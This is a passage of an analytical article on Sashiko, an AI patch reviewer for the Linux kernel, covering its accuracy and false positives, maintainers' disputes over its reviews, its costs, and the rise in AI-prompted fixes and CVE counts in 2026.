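About 81% of the reviews mentioned no pre-existing bugs, while in the other 19% these bugs took up an average of 28% of the text. Someone who sends in a small fix and gets one of those reviews learns about somebody else's bug, perhaps in code they barely know. For Novak, the problem with unplugging the camera would be such a bug. It is worth fixing, but if maintainers made her fix it before they accepted her length check, the original hole would stay open for longer.

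Publishing such a finding may also reveal an unfixed vulnerability. Under the November rules, a person who found the unplugging bug with an AI tool would post a fix and send the explanation privately. A public Sashiko review would contain the explanation and might appear before anyone had written a fix.

Bexelbie also tested whether Sashiko kept reporting the same existing bugs each time someone changed nearby code. Across 16 subsystems, only one pair of findings was similar enough to count as a repeat, and both came from similar patches by one author. The test compared wording, so it could have missed reviews that described one bug in different terms, as the two accounts of the missing zero byte did.

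Sashiko's results vary from run to run, as do the results of searching for bugs with AI tools, and Red Hat's slides list this as one of its weaknesses. Repeating a review can find more bugs, but three runs cost three times as much, and each can add false positives to check. Sashiko's specialist sessions are a partial alternative because each looks for something different instead of repeating the whole review.

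The merging stage works only within one review. When an author posts a new version of a patch, Sashiko reviews it again and may report an issue it missed the first time. Its findings may also conflict with those of other AI reviewers. Lougher said he added a check on block sizes because of a Sashiko finding, and that Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, then flagged the check as a problem. Andrew Morton, who handles memory-management patches and was also handling the SquashFS series, had sent him the second review on 23 November.

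Lougher replied that the endless fault-finding was exhausting and that contradictory reviews could keep an author making corrections forever. He asked Morton to stop handling SquashFS patches and said he had almost decided to give up maintaining the filesystem because of what he called weeks of harassment by Morton. But Claude Fable had found a real crash that could happen with debugging messages switched on. Morton wrote a fix for it and described most of the other findings as optional. If Morton had sent only the crash, Lougher would have had much less work to do in answering the review, but Morton would have had to sort the findings himself.

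The developers of an AI reviewer also have to balance missed bugs against false alarms. The day after the announcement, Gushchin told the kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes that Mason's prompts had at first put heavy emphasis on avoiding false alarms, which meant missing real problems. Mason was considering relaxing this. For a maintainer with little time, the earlier prompts may have been better.

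### Notes on each subsystem

A language model can work out what the code does, but possibly not what its developers intended, so Gushchin asked maintainers to contribute notes on their subsystems. Only some subsystems already had good notes. He wanted short lists of ideas that are hard to grasp from the code, and he warned that long documentation might make the reviews worse.

One sentence in such a note might have prevented an objection to one of Lougher's SquashFS patches. Claude Fable warned that the patch would reject disk images with extra padding between certain tables. Lougher, who created the format in 2002, answered that it had never allowed this padding. Somebody who knows the format has to write the note, and somebody has to correct it when the rules change, because an outdated note could cause the same false positive in every later review.

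More than 100 people have contributed to Sashiko and its prompts, according to Mitchell, and the project also uses developers' replies to improve them. More than 1,500 developers have replied on the public lists. A developer who explains why a finding is wrong often supplies the missing fact, but someone still has to turn the explanation into a general rule that doesn't hide real bugs elsewhere.

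Mason keeps his prompts in a repository outside the kernel source, but there is a good case for moving at least some of them into the kernel tree. A developer who changes a locking rule could then update the prompt that describes it in the same patch, and reviewers could check both. Someone reviewing a fix for an old stable kernel would automatically get the prompts that match that version. A short list of a subsystem's undocumented rules would help a newcomer as much as it helps a model.

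Prompts also contain advice about the models themselves, which is an argument against keeping them in the kernel tree. A sentence that stops one model from making a particular mistake may be useless with next year's model, and the kernel's release cycle is too slow for constant adjustments. Maintainers who want nothing to do with AI would have to review changes to these files, and the kernel would contain text tuned for a company's product. It would make sense to keep facts about the code in the kernel tree and instructions for particular models outside it. The kernel already has documentation for AI assistants, so the facts would fit there.

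### Running a review before posting

Many authors would prefer to learn about a mistake before everyone on a mailing list does, but the public service only reviews patches that have already been posted. Lougher posted a new version of his series on 25 November mainly to find out whether Sashiko would still report problems, and he planned to deal with the other AI reviewers afterwards. Everyone who follows the list therefore received another set of patches that he didn't consider final.

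Morton agreed that this was inconvenient. OpenNET reports that the cost to Google and the fear of abuse limit private reviews. Morton suggested allowing them for developers who already had a certain number of changes in the kernel, but this had not happened by 30 November. This requirement would keep out strangers who want free use of an expensive model, but also newcomers like Novak, who probably need a private review most.

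Authors can instead run Sashiko on their own computers. One command reviews the latest change in a local copy of the kernel without sending any email, but the author needs access to a language model and normally has to pay for it. In April, Nicolai Buchwitz proposed that the networking documentation point contributors to a tool for local reviews. He also wanted them to check Sashiko's website and deal with its findings themselves, so that maintainers wouldn't have to pass on the same questions.

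Private review is especially useful for a security fix. If Novak posts a patch that still accepts a 32-byte name, she draws attention to the faulty function before she has fully repaired it. A flawed fix can also do harm. By Kim's account, the repair for Dirty Frag made Fragnesia possible.

Even when run locally, Sashiko sends the patch, and possibly large parts of the kernel's code and history, to the company that provides the model. This hardly matters for a patch that Novak will publish the same afternoon, but uploading a fix for an embargoed vulnerability conflicts with Kroah-Hartman's advice never to upload anything that isn't public. Sashiko can use many models, so a developer could choose one that runs on their own machine, though a model small enough for that may find fewer bugs.

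### Depending on donated models

Corbet (2026), in *Development tools*, welcomed Sashiko but worried about what would happen when Google stopped paying for it. AI companies have a reason to give away access while they want people to depend on their models, but he expected the free access to end at some point. He recalled that Google once gave free phones to developers, who now have to buy their own. He hoped kernel developers would still be able to review code themselves when the free access ended.

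Nobody has published what the service costs, but it can be roughly estimated from the review that used 1.8 million tokens. At the prices implied by APNIC's estimate, $3 per million tokens for Sonnet and $15 for Opus, that review would cost about $5 with Sonnet or $27 with Opus. At those costs, 1,200 reviews a day would total between $2.4 million and $11.8 million a year. The higher figure is nearly as much as the $12.5 million that seven companies gave for the security of all open-source software.

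Google's actual cost could be very different, because Sashiko uses Gemini and Google doesn't pay the public price for its own models. Providers also often charge less for text that a model has recently received, and one review from March may not be typical. Still, the estimate suggests that a volunteer project could not easily take over the bill, while a group of large companies that depend on Linux could afford it.

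Because Sashiko is open source, the Linux Foundation could run it with another company's models if Google withdrew, and the networking developers already have a second source of access through Meta. But Gushchin's team had tested Sashiko mostly with Gemini and only slightly with Claude when they released it, so the prompts might need adjusting and the developers would have to measure the results again. The project could also save money by reviewing only the final version of each patch or only the riskiest subsystems, although authors would then learn about their mistakes later or not at all.

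## How accurate Sashiko is

An AI reviewer can miss a bug or report one that doesn't exist. Sashiko's developers have good data on the bugs it misses and much weaker data on its false positives.

### Bugs that human reviewers missed

When Gushchin announced Sashiko on 17 March 2026, he reported that it had found 53% of the bugs in a test using Gemini 3.1 Pro. He took the bugs from 1,000 recent fixes with Fixes: tags, which name the change that introduced each bug. A tester can have Sashiko review that change as if it were new and check whether the review mentions the bug. A couple of months earlier, the result had been in the low 30s. Gushchin credited the improvement to better models, better notes on the subsystems and changes to the review process.

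He had not filtered the 1,000 bugs, so they included build failures and performance problems that are very hard or impossible to see by reading a patch. He therefore doubted that any reviewer could find all 1,000.

Gushchin also pointed out that human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs, but that follows from how he chose them. He took bugs that had a later fix with a Fixes: tag, and nobody writes such a fix for a bug that a reviewer catches before it enters the kernel. Suppose that one week's patches contain 100 bugs and human reviewers catch 80. The test covers only the other 20. Sashiko would find about 11 of those, which would help, but the test doesn't show how many of the 80 it could have caught. In their introduction to the code, Sashiko's developers describe it as in some sense "already above the human level". The test supports a narrower claim, that Sashiko catches about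 half of the known bugs that human reviewers miss.

Every change in the test also contained a bug, so a tool that objected to every line of every patch would score very well. The 53% therefore does not measure how often Sashiko raises false alarms on patches without bugs.

Google published a newer figure in November 2026. Mitchell reports that Sashiko, now running Gemini 4 Carbon, found 75.8% of nearly 1,000 old bugs that had passed human review. The share it missed had fallen from 47% to 24% in eight months. Some of that improvement could be because the two tests may not have used the same bugs, and the newer model may have been trained on published fixes for older bugs.

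### False positives

To measure false alarms in the same way, Gushchin would need patches without any bugs, and in March he asked for a "vetted set of officially perfect commits". Stoakes, who helps maintain memory management, doubted that the kernel had any, even among his own. A patch that looks sound may contain a bug nobody has noticed, so a finding that looks like a false alarm may be correct.

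The estimates therefore come from people judging the reviews, and they disagree. On 16 May, Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, put the false positives at roughly 80 to 90%. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, replied that 80 to 90% of the findings he had seen were correct.

| Date (2026) | Who | Based on | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sashiko's developers | A limited number of reviews, checked by hand | Well within 20% false, most of them debatable |
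| May | Kozlowski | His own experience | 80–90% false |
| May | Roeck | His own experience | 80–90% correct |
| May | Gushchin | 1,500 email threads | About 85% correct, 10% false |

Kozlowski and Roeck could both be right about the patches they see. Suppose Sashiko reports four false positives for every 100 patches, whatever the subsystem. If it also finds 20 real bugs per 100 patches in one subsystem, 83% of its findings there are correct. If it finds only one in another subsystem, 80% of its findings there are false. Kozlowski copied his complaint to the mailing list for device trees, the files that describe a machine's hardware to the kernel. These files contain no locking or memory management, so they may have few real bugs.

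They may also have meant different things by "false positive". Gushchin wrote in March that Sashiko was rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes raised trivial issues. Torvalds, whom Mitchell quotes, thinks there is probably a reason for the flag even when Sashiko flags something unnecessarily. A maintainer with 50 patches waiting may count the same flag as a false positive.

Gushchin presented the largest analysis, which covered the 1,500 threads, at the storage and memory summit in May. The two percentages leave about 5% of the findings in neither group. Sashiko's accuracy was nearly 97% for findings it rated critical or high in severity.

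This is better evidence than one maintainer's impression, but it probably overstates Sashiko's accuracy. The maintainers who have asked for its emails are probably those who already found it useful. Developers who think a finding is nonsense may also delete it without replying, and Kozlowski had stopped reading the reviews.

The result for severe findings could still help maintainers. In March, Gushchin suggested emailing only reviews with critical or high-severity bugs, or sending everything to the author and copying maintainers only on serious concerns. If 97% is roughly right, maintainers who received only the serious findings would see few false alarms, but they would have to trust authors to deal with the rest.

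### The dispute in memory management

*The role of LLMs in patch review*, an LWN article by Daroc Alden, describes an argument that began with memory-management patches posted on 19 March 2026, two days after Sashiko's launch. Andrew Morton proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's feedback. Lorenzo Stoakes and other maintainers in the subsystem objected.

The day before those patches appeared, Stoakes had called Sashiko "definitely very useful" and said he was about to fix some bugs it had found in his own work. But he also found it "very confused" at times and much noisier than Mason's prompts running on Claude, and he thought it was too early to send its reviews by email. Dealing with that noise takes more time if authors are required to respond. They can ignore a poor comment on a website, but to answer it they must work out why it is wrong, and a maintainer then has to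 read the answer.

Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs, according to the blogger Brian Exelbierd (bexelbie). Stoakes replied that this was the rate per review and the rate for individual comments was worse.

The difference can be large. Suppose each comment has the same probability a of being right, independently of the others, and a review has n comments. The probability that the review contains at least one wrong comment is:

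1 − aⁿ

If each comment is right 90% of the time, 34% of four-comment reviews contain an error.

| Each comment is right | Two comments | Four comments | Eight comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of the time | 6% | 11% | 22% |
| 90% of the time | 19% | 34% | 57% |
| 80% of the time | 36% | 59% | 83% |

Morton counted the reviews that found a real bug, which makes the tool look more accurate than its individual comments are. If each comment has probability a of being correct, independently of the others, a review with n comments has a 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ chance of containing at least one correct comment. With two comments per review, each comment needs to be right only 37% of the time for 60% of reviews to contain a real bug. In bexelbie's sample from early April, reviews with findings had an average of 2.3, so Morton's 60% is compatible with most comments being wrong, though it doesn't prove that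 they were. Wrong comments may also cluster, because one misreading of a function can lead to several of them. In that case, fewer reviews would contain an error than the table suggests.

A 60% chance of learning about a real bug is a good reason for a patch's author to read the review, but a much weaker reason to make maintainers read an answer to every comment. Paolo Bonzini, a kernel developer, took a similar view in an LWN comment of 1 April, *Everyone insane or what?* (pbonzini, 2026). He wrote that Sashiko had found six things worth changing in a recent patch series of his. He thought developers submitting complex patches should look at its reviews before taking up a maintainer's time, but that maintainers should not have to look at them yet.

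Bonzini said that most developers he had talked to found the rate of false positives acceptable, and that human reviewers have them too, but "we just call them questions instead". A reader called pm215 answered that a person who asks a mistaken question learns from the reply, whereas a tool's false positives help nobody. pm215 also cited the developers of Coverity, a commercial static analyser, who considered a false-positive rate above 30% definitely bad and aimed for less than 20%. They had also found that people reject a tool if its first few reports are poor.

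By that standard, the rate Sashiko's developers estimated was acceptable and the rate Kozlowski estimated was disastrous. Bonzini thought people could tolerate a higher rate of wrong reports from a tool that looks up related code. pm215 objected that a wrong report takes just as long to dismiss, whatever tool produced it. It may take longer with a language model, since a developer has to refute a plausible argument rather than just a one-line warning.

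False positives can also make the code worse. An LWN reader, iabervon (2026), pointed out in *False positive identification rate* that people usually assume a developer won't act on a mistaken comment. If developers change sound code to satisfy the reviewer, they may introduce new bugs. A tool could then find half of the existing bugs and still do harm. The published figures don't count such changes. The risk is probably greatest for newcomers, who find it hardest to tell a maintainer that the reviewer is wrong.

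On 2 April, calvinowens (2026) wrote in *Neat* that Sashiko had correctly spotted an obvious problem but proposed confusing solutions. calvinowens had often found having to reject false positives a useful exercise, but added that someone in a hurry might reasonably see it as a waste of time.

Some of the disagreement about Sashiko is not about accuracy. In the May thread that Kozlowski started, Laurent Pinchart opposed forcing authors to act on AI reviews because he thought each developer should make the ethical choice of whether to use a closed-source model. Mauro Carvalho Chehab wanted authors to consider reports from any bot. He thought a model with only 20 to 30% of a human reviewer's accuracy would be worthwhile if it were good at catching security problems. But Sashiko had sent nine replies to his 13-patch series, and he wanted one short email instead.

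### New findings in every version

Chuck Lever, who maintains the kernel's NFS file server, resubmitted a series of 18 patches seven or eight times because Sashiko kept reporting new problems. This can happen even if most of the findings are right. Suppose a series contains ten real problems, and each review has a 50% chance of finding each one that remains. After four rounds of review and correction, there is a 48% chance that at least one is left. The corrections may also introduce new bugs.

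A modest rate of false positives has a similar effect on a long series. If Sashiko wrongly flags one sound patch in ten, the chance that all 18 pass is 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. An author who kept resubmitting a perfect series until it passed would need nearly seven rounds on average, or 1.4 if Sashiko flagged only one sound patch in 50. These figures assume that patches and rounds are independent, which is not quite realistic, but they show why waiting for a clean review is a poor rule for a long series.

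In May, Chehab said he wanted to run a model of his choice before posting patches, and expected any decent model to report most of the major issues. Gushchin replied that "we're not quite there yet", because models find different bugs and produce different false positives. He called the variation from run to run unfortunate, but didn't promise to make the results repeatable.

Developers outside the kernel have had the same trouble. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a change to Anthropic's coding tool that went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight. But that happened inside a company, with an AI model writing most of the code, whereas every round on a kernel mailing list takes up other people's time. An author in Lever's position would do better to run the review several times privately, fix what is worth fixing, and explain in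 the next version why the remaining findings are wrong.

### Known bugs, reported again

Ted Ts'o, the ext4 maintainer, complained that Sashiko repeatedly reported problems the filesystem's developers already knew about. This seems to contradict bexelbie's study, in which most reviews mentioned no pre-existing bugs and almost no finding was repeated.

The way bexelbie looked for repeats may explain the difference between the two. The comparison sampled 500 sets of patches from the main kernel list as of 1 April, two weeks after the launch, and included subsystems with as few as five reviewed patches. If a known bug is in code that 2% of a subsystem's patches touch, the chance that two or more of five patches touch that code is only 0.4%, but about four of 200 patches will. A maintainer like Ts'o, who sees most of the patches to one filesystem for months, can therefore get the same report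 repeatedly, even though a small sample contains no repeats and each author sees the bug only once.

A report of a known bug is a true positive, so a tool could be perfectly accurate and still report nothing new to Ts'o. The study by bexelbie didn't test whether the findings were correct, so it could not settle the argument between Morton and Stoakes.

Ts'o and the other ext4 developers decided the reviews were worth having anyway. They first had Sashiko send them only to patch authors and the maintainer. On 17 May, Ts'o reported in Kozlowski's thread that people were satisfied with the rate of false positives and that the developers would ask for the reviews to be sent to the whole ext4 list. The known problems would bother them less if Sashiko could check its findings against the database of existing bugs that Gushchin was planning in April.

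### Whether fewer bugs reach the kernel

Kozlowski's thread began because Sashiko had started in May to send a Reviewed-by line when it found no problems in a patch. Reviewers use that line to vouch for a patch, and Kozlowski objected that a tool can't vouch for anything. Corbet, who wrote the rule, said he had been thinking of human reviewers. Gushchin stopped the practice the same day Kozlowski complained. Kroah-Hartman suggested an ordinary sentence reporting that the tool had found no problems.

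A clean review is some evidence that a change is sound. Mitchell reported in November 2026 that Google had tracked 21,500 changes in the mainline. Of those with a clean review, 0.9% needed a follow-up fix within 60 days, compared with 7.6% of those that maintainers merged despite a critical warning.

The second group was therefore about eight times as likely to need a fix, but Sashiko's accuracy may not explain the whole difference. A one-line patch is more likely to get a clean review and less likely to contain a bug than a patch that rewrites a driver. A fairer comparison would use patches of similar size from the same subsystem. A public warning may also lead someone to look for the bug and fix it sooner.

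The 7.6% is compatible with Gushchin's figure of 97% accuracy for severe findings, which covered a different group of patches. Authors usually correct a real bug before a maintainer merges the patch, so the patches merged with a warning are mostly those whose authors or maintainers disagreed with it. Some of the other 92.4% of critical warnings may also identify real bugs that take longer than 60 days to surface.

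Google also compared whole releases. In the 18 Linux releases before Sashiko, an average of 3.4% of changes needed a fix within 60 days. The share fell to 2.8% in 7.1 and 2.2% in 7.2. Google called this encouraging but said it could not attribute the whole decline to Sashiko.

The caution is justified, especially for 7.1. Torvalds closed the 7.1 merge window less than six weeks after Gushchin announced Sashiko, so developers had probably posted much of the code before they could see a review. The drop in 7.2 is more promising, but by then developers were also using other AI tools to check their work. Overloaded maintainers may also have taken longer to fix bugs, which would lower the 60-day figure without improving the code. And an average over 18 releases doesn't show how much the rate normally varies between releases.

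Google also linked Sashiko to more than 2,000 mainline kernel changes in 2026. That is strong evidence that it finds real problems, but developers might have found some of them without it.

A randomized trial would give a clearer answer. On lists whose maintainers agreed, Google could withhold the reviews of half the patches for a few months and then compare how many in each half needed fixes. It would have to release any critical warning immediately, because few maintainers would knowingly let a serious bug into the kernel for an experiment. The trial would therefore measure only the value of the less serious findings, which Morton and Stoakes were most likely to disagree about.

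## Releasing the fixes and counting vulnerabilities

When the webcam driver's maintainer accepts Novak's corrected patch, the length check is in one developer's tree and on a public mailing list, but no user has it yet.

### From the maintainer's tree to users

Suppose the maintainer accepts the patch on a Wednesday and asks Torvalds to pull it on Friday. The fix comes out on Sunday in the next release candidate. Few people run release candidates, so most users have to wait for the stable team to copy the fix into the series they use. Novak's Fixes: tag identifies a change that first appeared in 6.12, so the team can leave older series such as 5.10 alone. Anyone can already read the fix at this point, but a distribution still has to build and test a new kernel package, and the user has to install it and restart the computer.

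Users must also run a series that still receives fixes. On 2 September 2026, Kroah-Hartman released 7.1.13, ended the 7.1 series and told people to move to 7.2, according to his post as Greg K-H. Version 7.1 had come out less than three months earlier.

Besides tags, the stable team has a tool called AUTOSEL, which looks for fixes that their authors forgot to tag. In a discussion started by Thorsten Leemhuis, who tracks regressions (things that worked in an earlier version and no longer do), one developer complained that AUTOSEL had picked patches that weren't fixes. Vlastimil Babka distinguished between suggesting forgotten fixes and "mindlessly applying everything AUTOSEL flags", and said the latter seemed to be on hold.

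Artem Tashkinov doubted that the stable releases were suited to emergencies. Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, quotes him as saying that the current model "fractures" when a serious flaw like Copy Fail affects a core subsystem, because developers have to produce a whole new release such as 7.0.4. Kroah-Hartman advises installing every release, which is easy enough for someone with one laptop, but a company with thousands of servers has to test each release and restart the machines.

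### Minor fixes late in a cycle

A week after complaining about the security list, Torvalds released 7.1-rc5 and complained about its patches. He wrote in the message, which Leemhuis reposted, that the release candidate was much bigger than usual and that most of it was "totally trivial stuff to random drivers". AI code review had prompted several of the patch series. Torvalds wanted developers to put non-critical fixes for old problems in linux-next, a tree that collects code for the next version, and send them to him in the next merge window. Developers were supposed to be looking for regressions this late in a cycle.

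Torvalds's reason was that even a trivial fix has a small chance of breaking something, and these chances add up. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reports that 7.2-rc7, in August, contained more than 400 fixes from over 230 contributors. If each of 400 fixes had a 0.5% chance of causing a new problem, the chance of at least one would be 87%. The seventh release candidate is often the last or next to last, so testers would have only a week or two to find the problem.

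Waiting usually does little harm. LWN's *The rest of the 7.2 merge window* records that Torvalds closed the window on 28 June, so a fix held back from 7.1-rc5 could enter the mainline three to five weeks later. That delay hardly matters for a bug that users have lived with for ten years. Novak's patch for the webcam bug can wait if only an administrator can trigger the bug, but if any user can, it should go in immediately under the exception Torvalds made for serious problems.

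Because kernel developers don't label security fixes, an urgent fix can look like one of the trivial ones Torvalds wants to postpone. A maintainer who has a private report of the bug can insist that its fix not be postponed, but nobody may have realized that some of the other fixes matter for security. Those fixes would stay in linux-next for weeks, where an attacker could read them.

Leemhuis wondered whether regression fixes needed their own tag. Babka thought the Fixes: tag might be enough, since a fix for a change made in the latest merge window almost certainly repairs a regression. But he expected the stable maintainers to ignore Torvalds's advice. If they copy a postponed fix into 7.1 as soon as it enters the mainline, 7.1 users still risk a new problem, just a few weeks later.

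The warning in May did not make the later release candidates small. By August, Torvalds was calling their size part of a "new normal" and attributing it to reviews by AI tools. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the 7.4 merge window, which closed on 1 November, was the largest ever, and that Torvalds preferred getting AI-prompted fixes then to getting them late. His warning may therefore have contributed to the record by moving some of the work into the merge window.

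### What a CVE count can show

The kernel project normally assigns a CVE once a fix has reached a stable kernel. According to unclestephen (2026), in *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз*, a news item on a Russian Linux site, the developers deliberately give CVEs to a wide range of fixes because the kernel's position in the system means almost any bug in it might affect security. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) defines a vulnerability as any weakness that affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Many ordinary bugs meet this definition because they can crash a machine, which makes it unavailable.

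Most kernel CVEs don't matter to any particular user, since one computer runs only a small part of the code. According to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026), the vast majority are low priority or affect obsolete drivers and features.

The number of CVEs in a release depends on how many bugs the kernel contains (B), what share of them developers find and fix during the cycle (f), and what share of those fixes get a CVE (c).

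CVEs = B × f × c

Suppose the kernel contains 50,000 bugs (B) and all of them would qualify for a CVE, so that c is 1. If developers fix 1% of them in a cycle, the release has 500 CVEs. If AI tools help them fix 4%, it has 2,000, even though the kernel started with the same number of bugs. The kernel is then somewhat safer, because 1,500 more bugs are gone. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows B, but the example shows why a rising CVE count can reflect more searching.

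More searching can still endanger users for a while, because every published fix reveals a bug that remains on machines without the update. Rupture Brief Tech's *Phoronix Reads Greg Kroah-Hartman's Slide as Putting 2026 Linux Kernel Security Fixes* (2026) relays figures that Kroah-Hartman gave in September at Kernel Recipes, a conference in Paris. The average time from a flaw's discovery to a working exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to seven in 2026. He considered people who don't update their systems the bigger problem.

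The count is also a poor way to compare the kernel with other software, because organizations assign CVEs differently. In Kroah-Hartman's tally for the first half of 2026, which OpenNET (2026) reproduces, Linux had 2,308 CVEs, Google had 1,752 and Microsoft had 843. The kernel project usually assigns a separate CVE to each fix, whereas one Firefox CVE covered 155 vulnerabilities and another covered 110.

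The number of CVEs is itself a problem for administrators. In July, the kernel project published 432 in two days. Schaumann of Akamai, which runs a large network of servers, told the oss-security list that reviewing and patching each one separately was becoming impractical. SC Media reports that he suggested either reacting only to critical flaws as they appear or updating every machine once a week. He acknowledged that large organizations would struggle with weekly updates because of slow testing and contracts with their customers.

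### The figures for 2026

Torvalds said in May that the last two releases had each had about 20% more commits (accepted changes), which was the first widely quoted figure for the growth in patches. He had already noticed the pattern on the mailing list. In LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026), he suspected that AI tools were behind a continued run of "more patches than usual".

The table compares the number of commits in each merge window with the approximate number of CVEs fixed in each release. The news site Phoronix counted the commits, and Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) lists the counts. The CVE figures come from a slide that Kroah-Hartman posted on 28 August.

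| Version | Commits in the merge window | CVEs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 6.19 | 13,229 | About 500 |
| 7.0 | 12,468 | About 1,000 |
| 7.1 | 13,963 | About 1,000 |
| 7.2 | 14,395 | Over 1,500 |
| 7.3 | 16,267 | Not on the slide |
| 7.4 | 19,671 | Not on the slide |

The merge windows don't show Torvalds's 20% increase. The 7.0 merge window was about 5% smaller than the average for the previous five versions, and the 7.1 window was about 6% larger. If his figure was right, the extra changes must have come after the merge windows closed, which would fit his complaints about large release candidates. Growth in the merge windows became obvious only with 7.3 and 7.4. LWN's numbers are lower (13,412 for 7.2) because it leaves out merge commits, which only record the combining of two trees.

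The number of CVEs doubled in 7.0 even though that merge window was slightly smaller than the one before, so more development can't explain the rise. Either more of the changes fixed security-related bugs or the project assigned CVEs more readily, and nothing suggests that its policy changed. When someone asked Kroah-Hartman what the slide counted, he answered "Fixed", so it doesn't show that 7.2 introduced 1,500 new vulnerabilities. He hinted at the cause by joking that some random tools seemed to have become a little better at finding bugs.

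Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that the slide showed more than 1,500 CVEs for 7.2, and that the figure of nearly 2,000 per release in several early September headlines was a projection for 7.3. The projection seems to have been about right. According to Rupture Brief Tech's account of the conference, Kroah-Hartman said in September that the number had quadrupled from about 500 and that the project was fixing 33 CVEs a day, which would be about 2,100 over a nine-week cycle.

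On 30 November, Kroah-Hartman reported that the kernel project had assigned more than 20,000 CVEs in total. His table lists 9,787 for 2026 and 2,667 for 2025, so nearly half of all kernel CVEs date from the first 11 months of 2026. The 2025 figure averages about seven a day, but he said in 2025 that the project was assigning 13 a day. This may be because the table sorts CVEs by the year of the fix, while the daily rate included CVEs for older fixes.

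These later figures seem to contradict what Kroah-Hartman told Vaughan-Nichols in May. Asked whether security problems were getting worse, he answered "Maybe?" and said he didn't see "any real uptick in our actual bug fixes". Version 7.0 had been out for six weeks by then, and his slide later showed that it fixed twice as many CVEs as earlier releases.

Kroah-Hartman's remark was reasonable given the more limited evidence he had in May, but it was out of date by the end of the summer. The 2,308 CVEs for the first half of the year come to about 13 a day. If the totals from the two tallies are comparable, the project assigned the other 7,479 between July and November, or about 49 a day. Some of those were probably for fixes from the spring, since the project publishes CVEs in large batches, as it did in July. Kroah-Hartman was also talking about all bug fixes, and only some of them receive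 CVEs.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

None of these totals counts bugs found with AI tools separately, though some individual CVEs mention AI use. For example, unclestephen lists four CVEs in an Intel graphics driver that credit AI-assisted analysis, which Intel's security staff then confirmed. But most records of this kind depend on people volunteering the information.

The tags on patches aren't much help either. A copy of LWN's statistics for 7.0 on dr.molodetz.nl counts only 31 commits tagged as AI-assisted, equal to about one in 400 of the changes in the merge window alone. Yet Torvalds thought AI tools had noticeably increased the number of patches in that release. The LWN article also notes an increase in first-time contributors and suggests that quite a few of them were probably using language models.

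In September, Torvalds joked that AI was the reason Linux 7.3-rc2 was so big, with 615 commits from 292 contributors. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* pointed out that the tag could have provided an actual figure for AI's contribution if developers had used it. Posch reported that maintainers stopped requiring the tag a month later.

Kicinski gave the best estimate for one part of the kernel, networking. In the request for Linux 7.3 in which he called the networking developers overwhelmed, he wrote that he and Abeni had handled 632 patches for the current version and 648 for the next. He judged that between a third and a half of those 648, or roughly 215 to 325, were low-priority fixes, clean-ups and clarifications prompted by AI tools. This is one maintainer's judgment about one busy subsystem, but he had handled the patches himself.

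### Signs of a peak in November

Torvalds released 7.4-rc2 on 8 November. In the announcement, quoted by Slashdot, he repeated a claim from Alexei Starovoitov, who leads the BPF subsystem, that fixes there were "now coming in faster than the new reports". Torvalds said this "sounds lovely if true". He thought most other areas hadn't reached that point yet, but that BPF's progress might be a sign that the situation was starting to improve.

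Tom's Hardware went further than Torvalds by describing this as BPF having more AI-written fixes than bug reports. Torvalds wrote that AI had driven much of the work in the release candidate, but he didn't say how many of the BPF fixes an AI tool had written. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026), he also planned to stop mentioning AI fixes in his announcements because people could take them for granted. Outsiders will then have less evidence of how common these fixes are.

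If Starovoitov is right, BPF's backlog is shrinking. With 300 open bugs, 40 new ones a week and 50 fixes a week, it would take 30 weeks to clear. But comparing fixes with reports is only a rough measure. One fix can settle ten duplicate reports, so a backlog can shrink even when reports outnumber fixes. If many fixes are for bugs nobody reported, as most of Lougher's SquashFS patches were, the backlog can grow even though there are more fixes than reports.

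The size of 7.4 is evidence against a peak, but it has several explanations. Its merge window had 21% more commits than 7.3's and about 50% more than was normal in 2025. Torvalds mainly credited AI tools, but thought developers might also have rushed to get their work in because they expected 7.4 to become a long-term release. Linuxiac adds that much of the first release candidate's apparent size came from edits made with Coccinelle, a tool that repeats the same change across many files. The second release candidate was large partly because it included code that Torvalds had been too busy to merge earlier.

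Those explanations are less useful for 7.4-rc5, which came out on 29 November, three weeks after Torvalds's remark about the tide. By that stage a release should be getting smaller. *Linus Torvalds lanza Linux 7.4-rc5 con una avalancha de correcciones* (González, 2026) quotes him as saying that rc5 contained a bit of everything, then correcting himself because it was more than "a bit".

Many other AI findings have not entered the release process. According to Rupture Brief Tech, Sashiko has collected about 5,000 possible bugs in existing code that nobody set out to fix, and nobody has time to maintain the database. Some are surely false positives, but even if only half are real, that is nearly as many bugs as the kernel project assigned CVEs to in 2025.

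### The reviewer who stepped back

In the same week that Torvalds wondered about a peak, Lorenzo Stoakes told the kernel mailing list that he could no longer review patches outside the areas he maintains. TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down* quotes his email, in which he blames the number of "AI-generated series" and apologizes for wanting a more manageable inbox. He stopped reviewing other people's parts of memory management, including its Rust code. He remained a maintainer, though some headlines suggested otherwise.

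In the email, he complains about volume and doesn't mention quality. He was blunter elsewhere, telling *The Register* that AI submissions had gone from "once a week" to "half of what I see in review". Tom's Hardware quotes him saying "we're only at the start of this". He wasn't objecting to AI tools in general, since he had praised Sashiko in March.

His withdrawal is one person's decision, and it doesn't contradict Starovoitov, because they work on different subsystems and Torvalds had said that most areas hadn't caught up. But it shows how a peak could be misleading. The number of patches that enter the kernel depends on reviewers as well as authors, so if enough reviewers leave, the totals fall even if people send as many patches as before.

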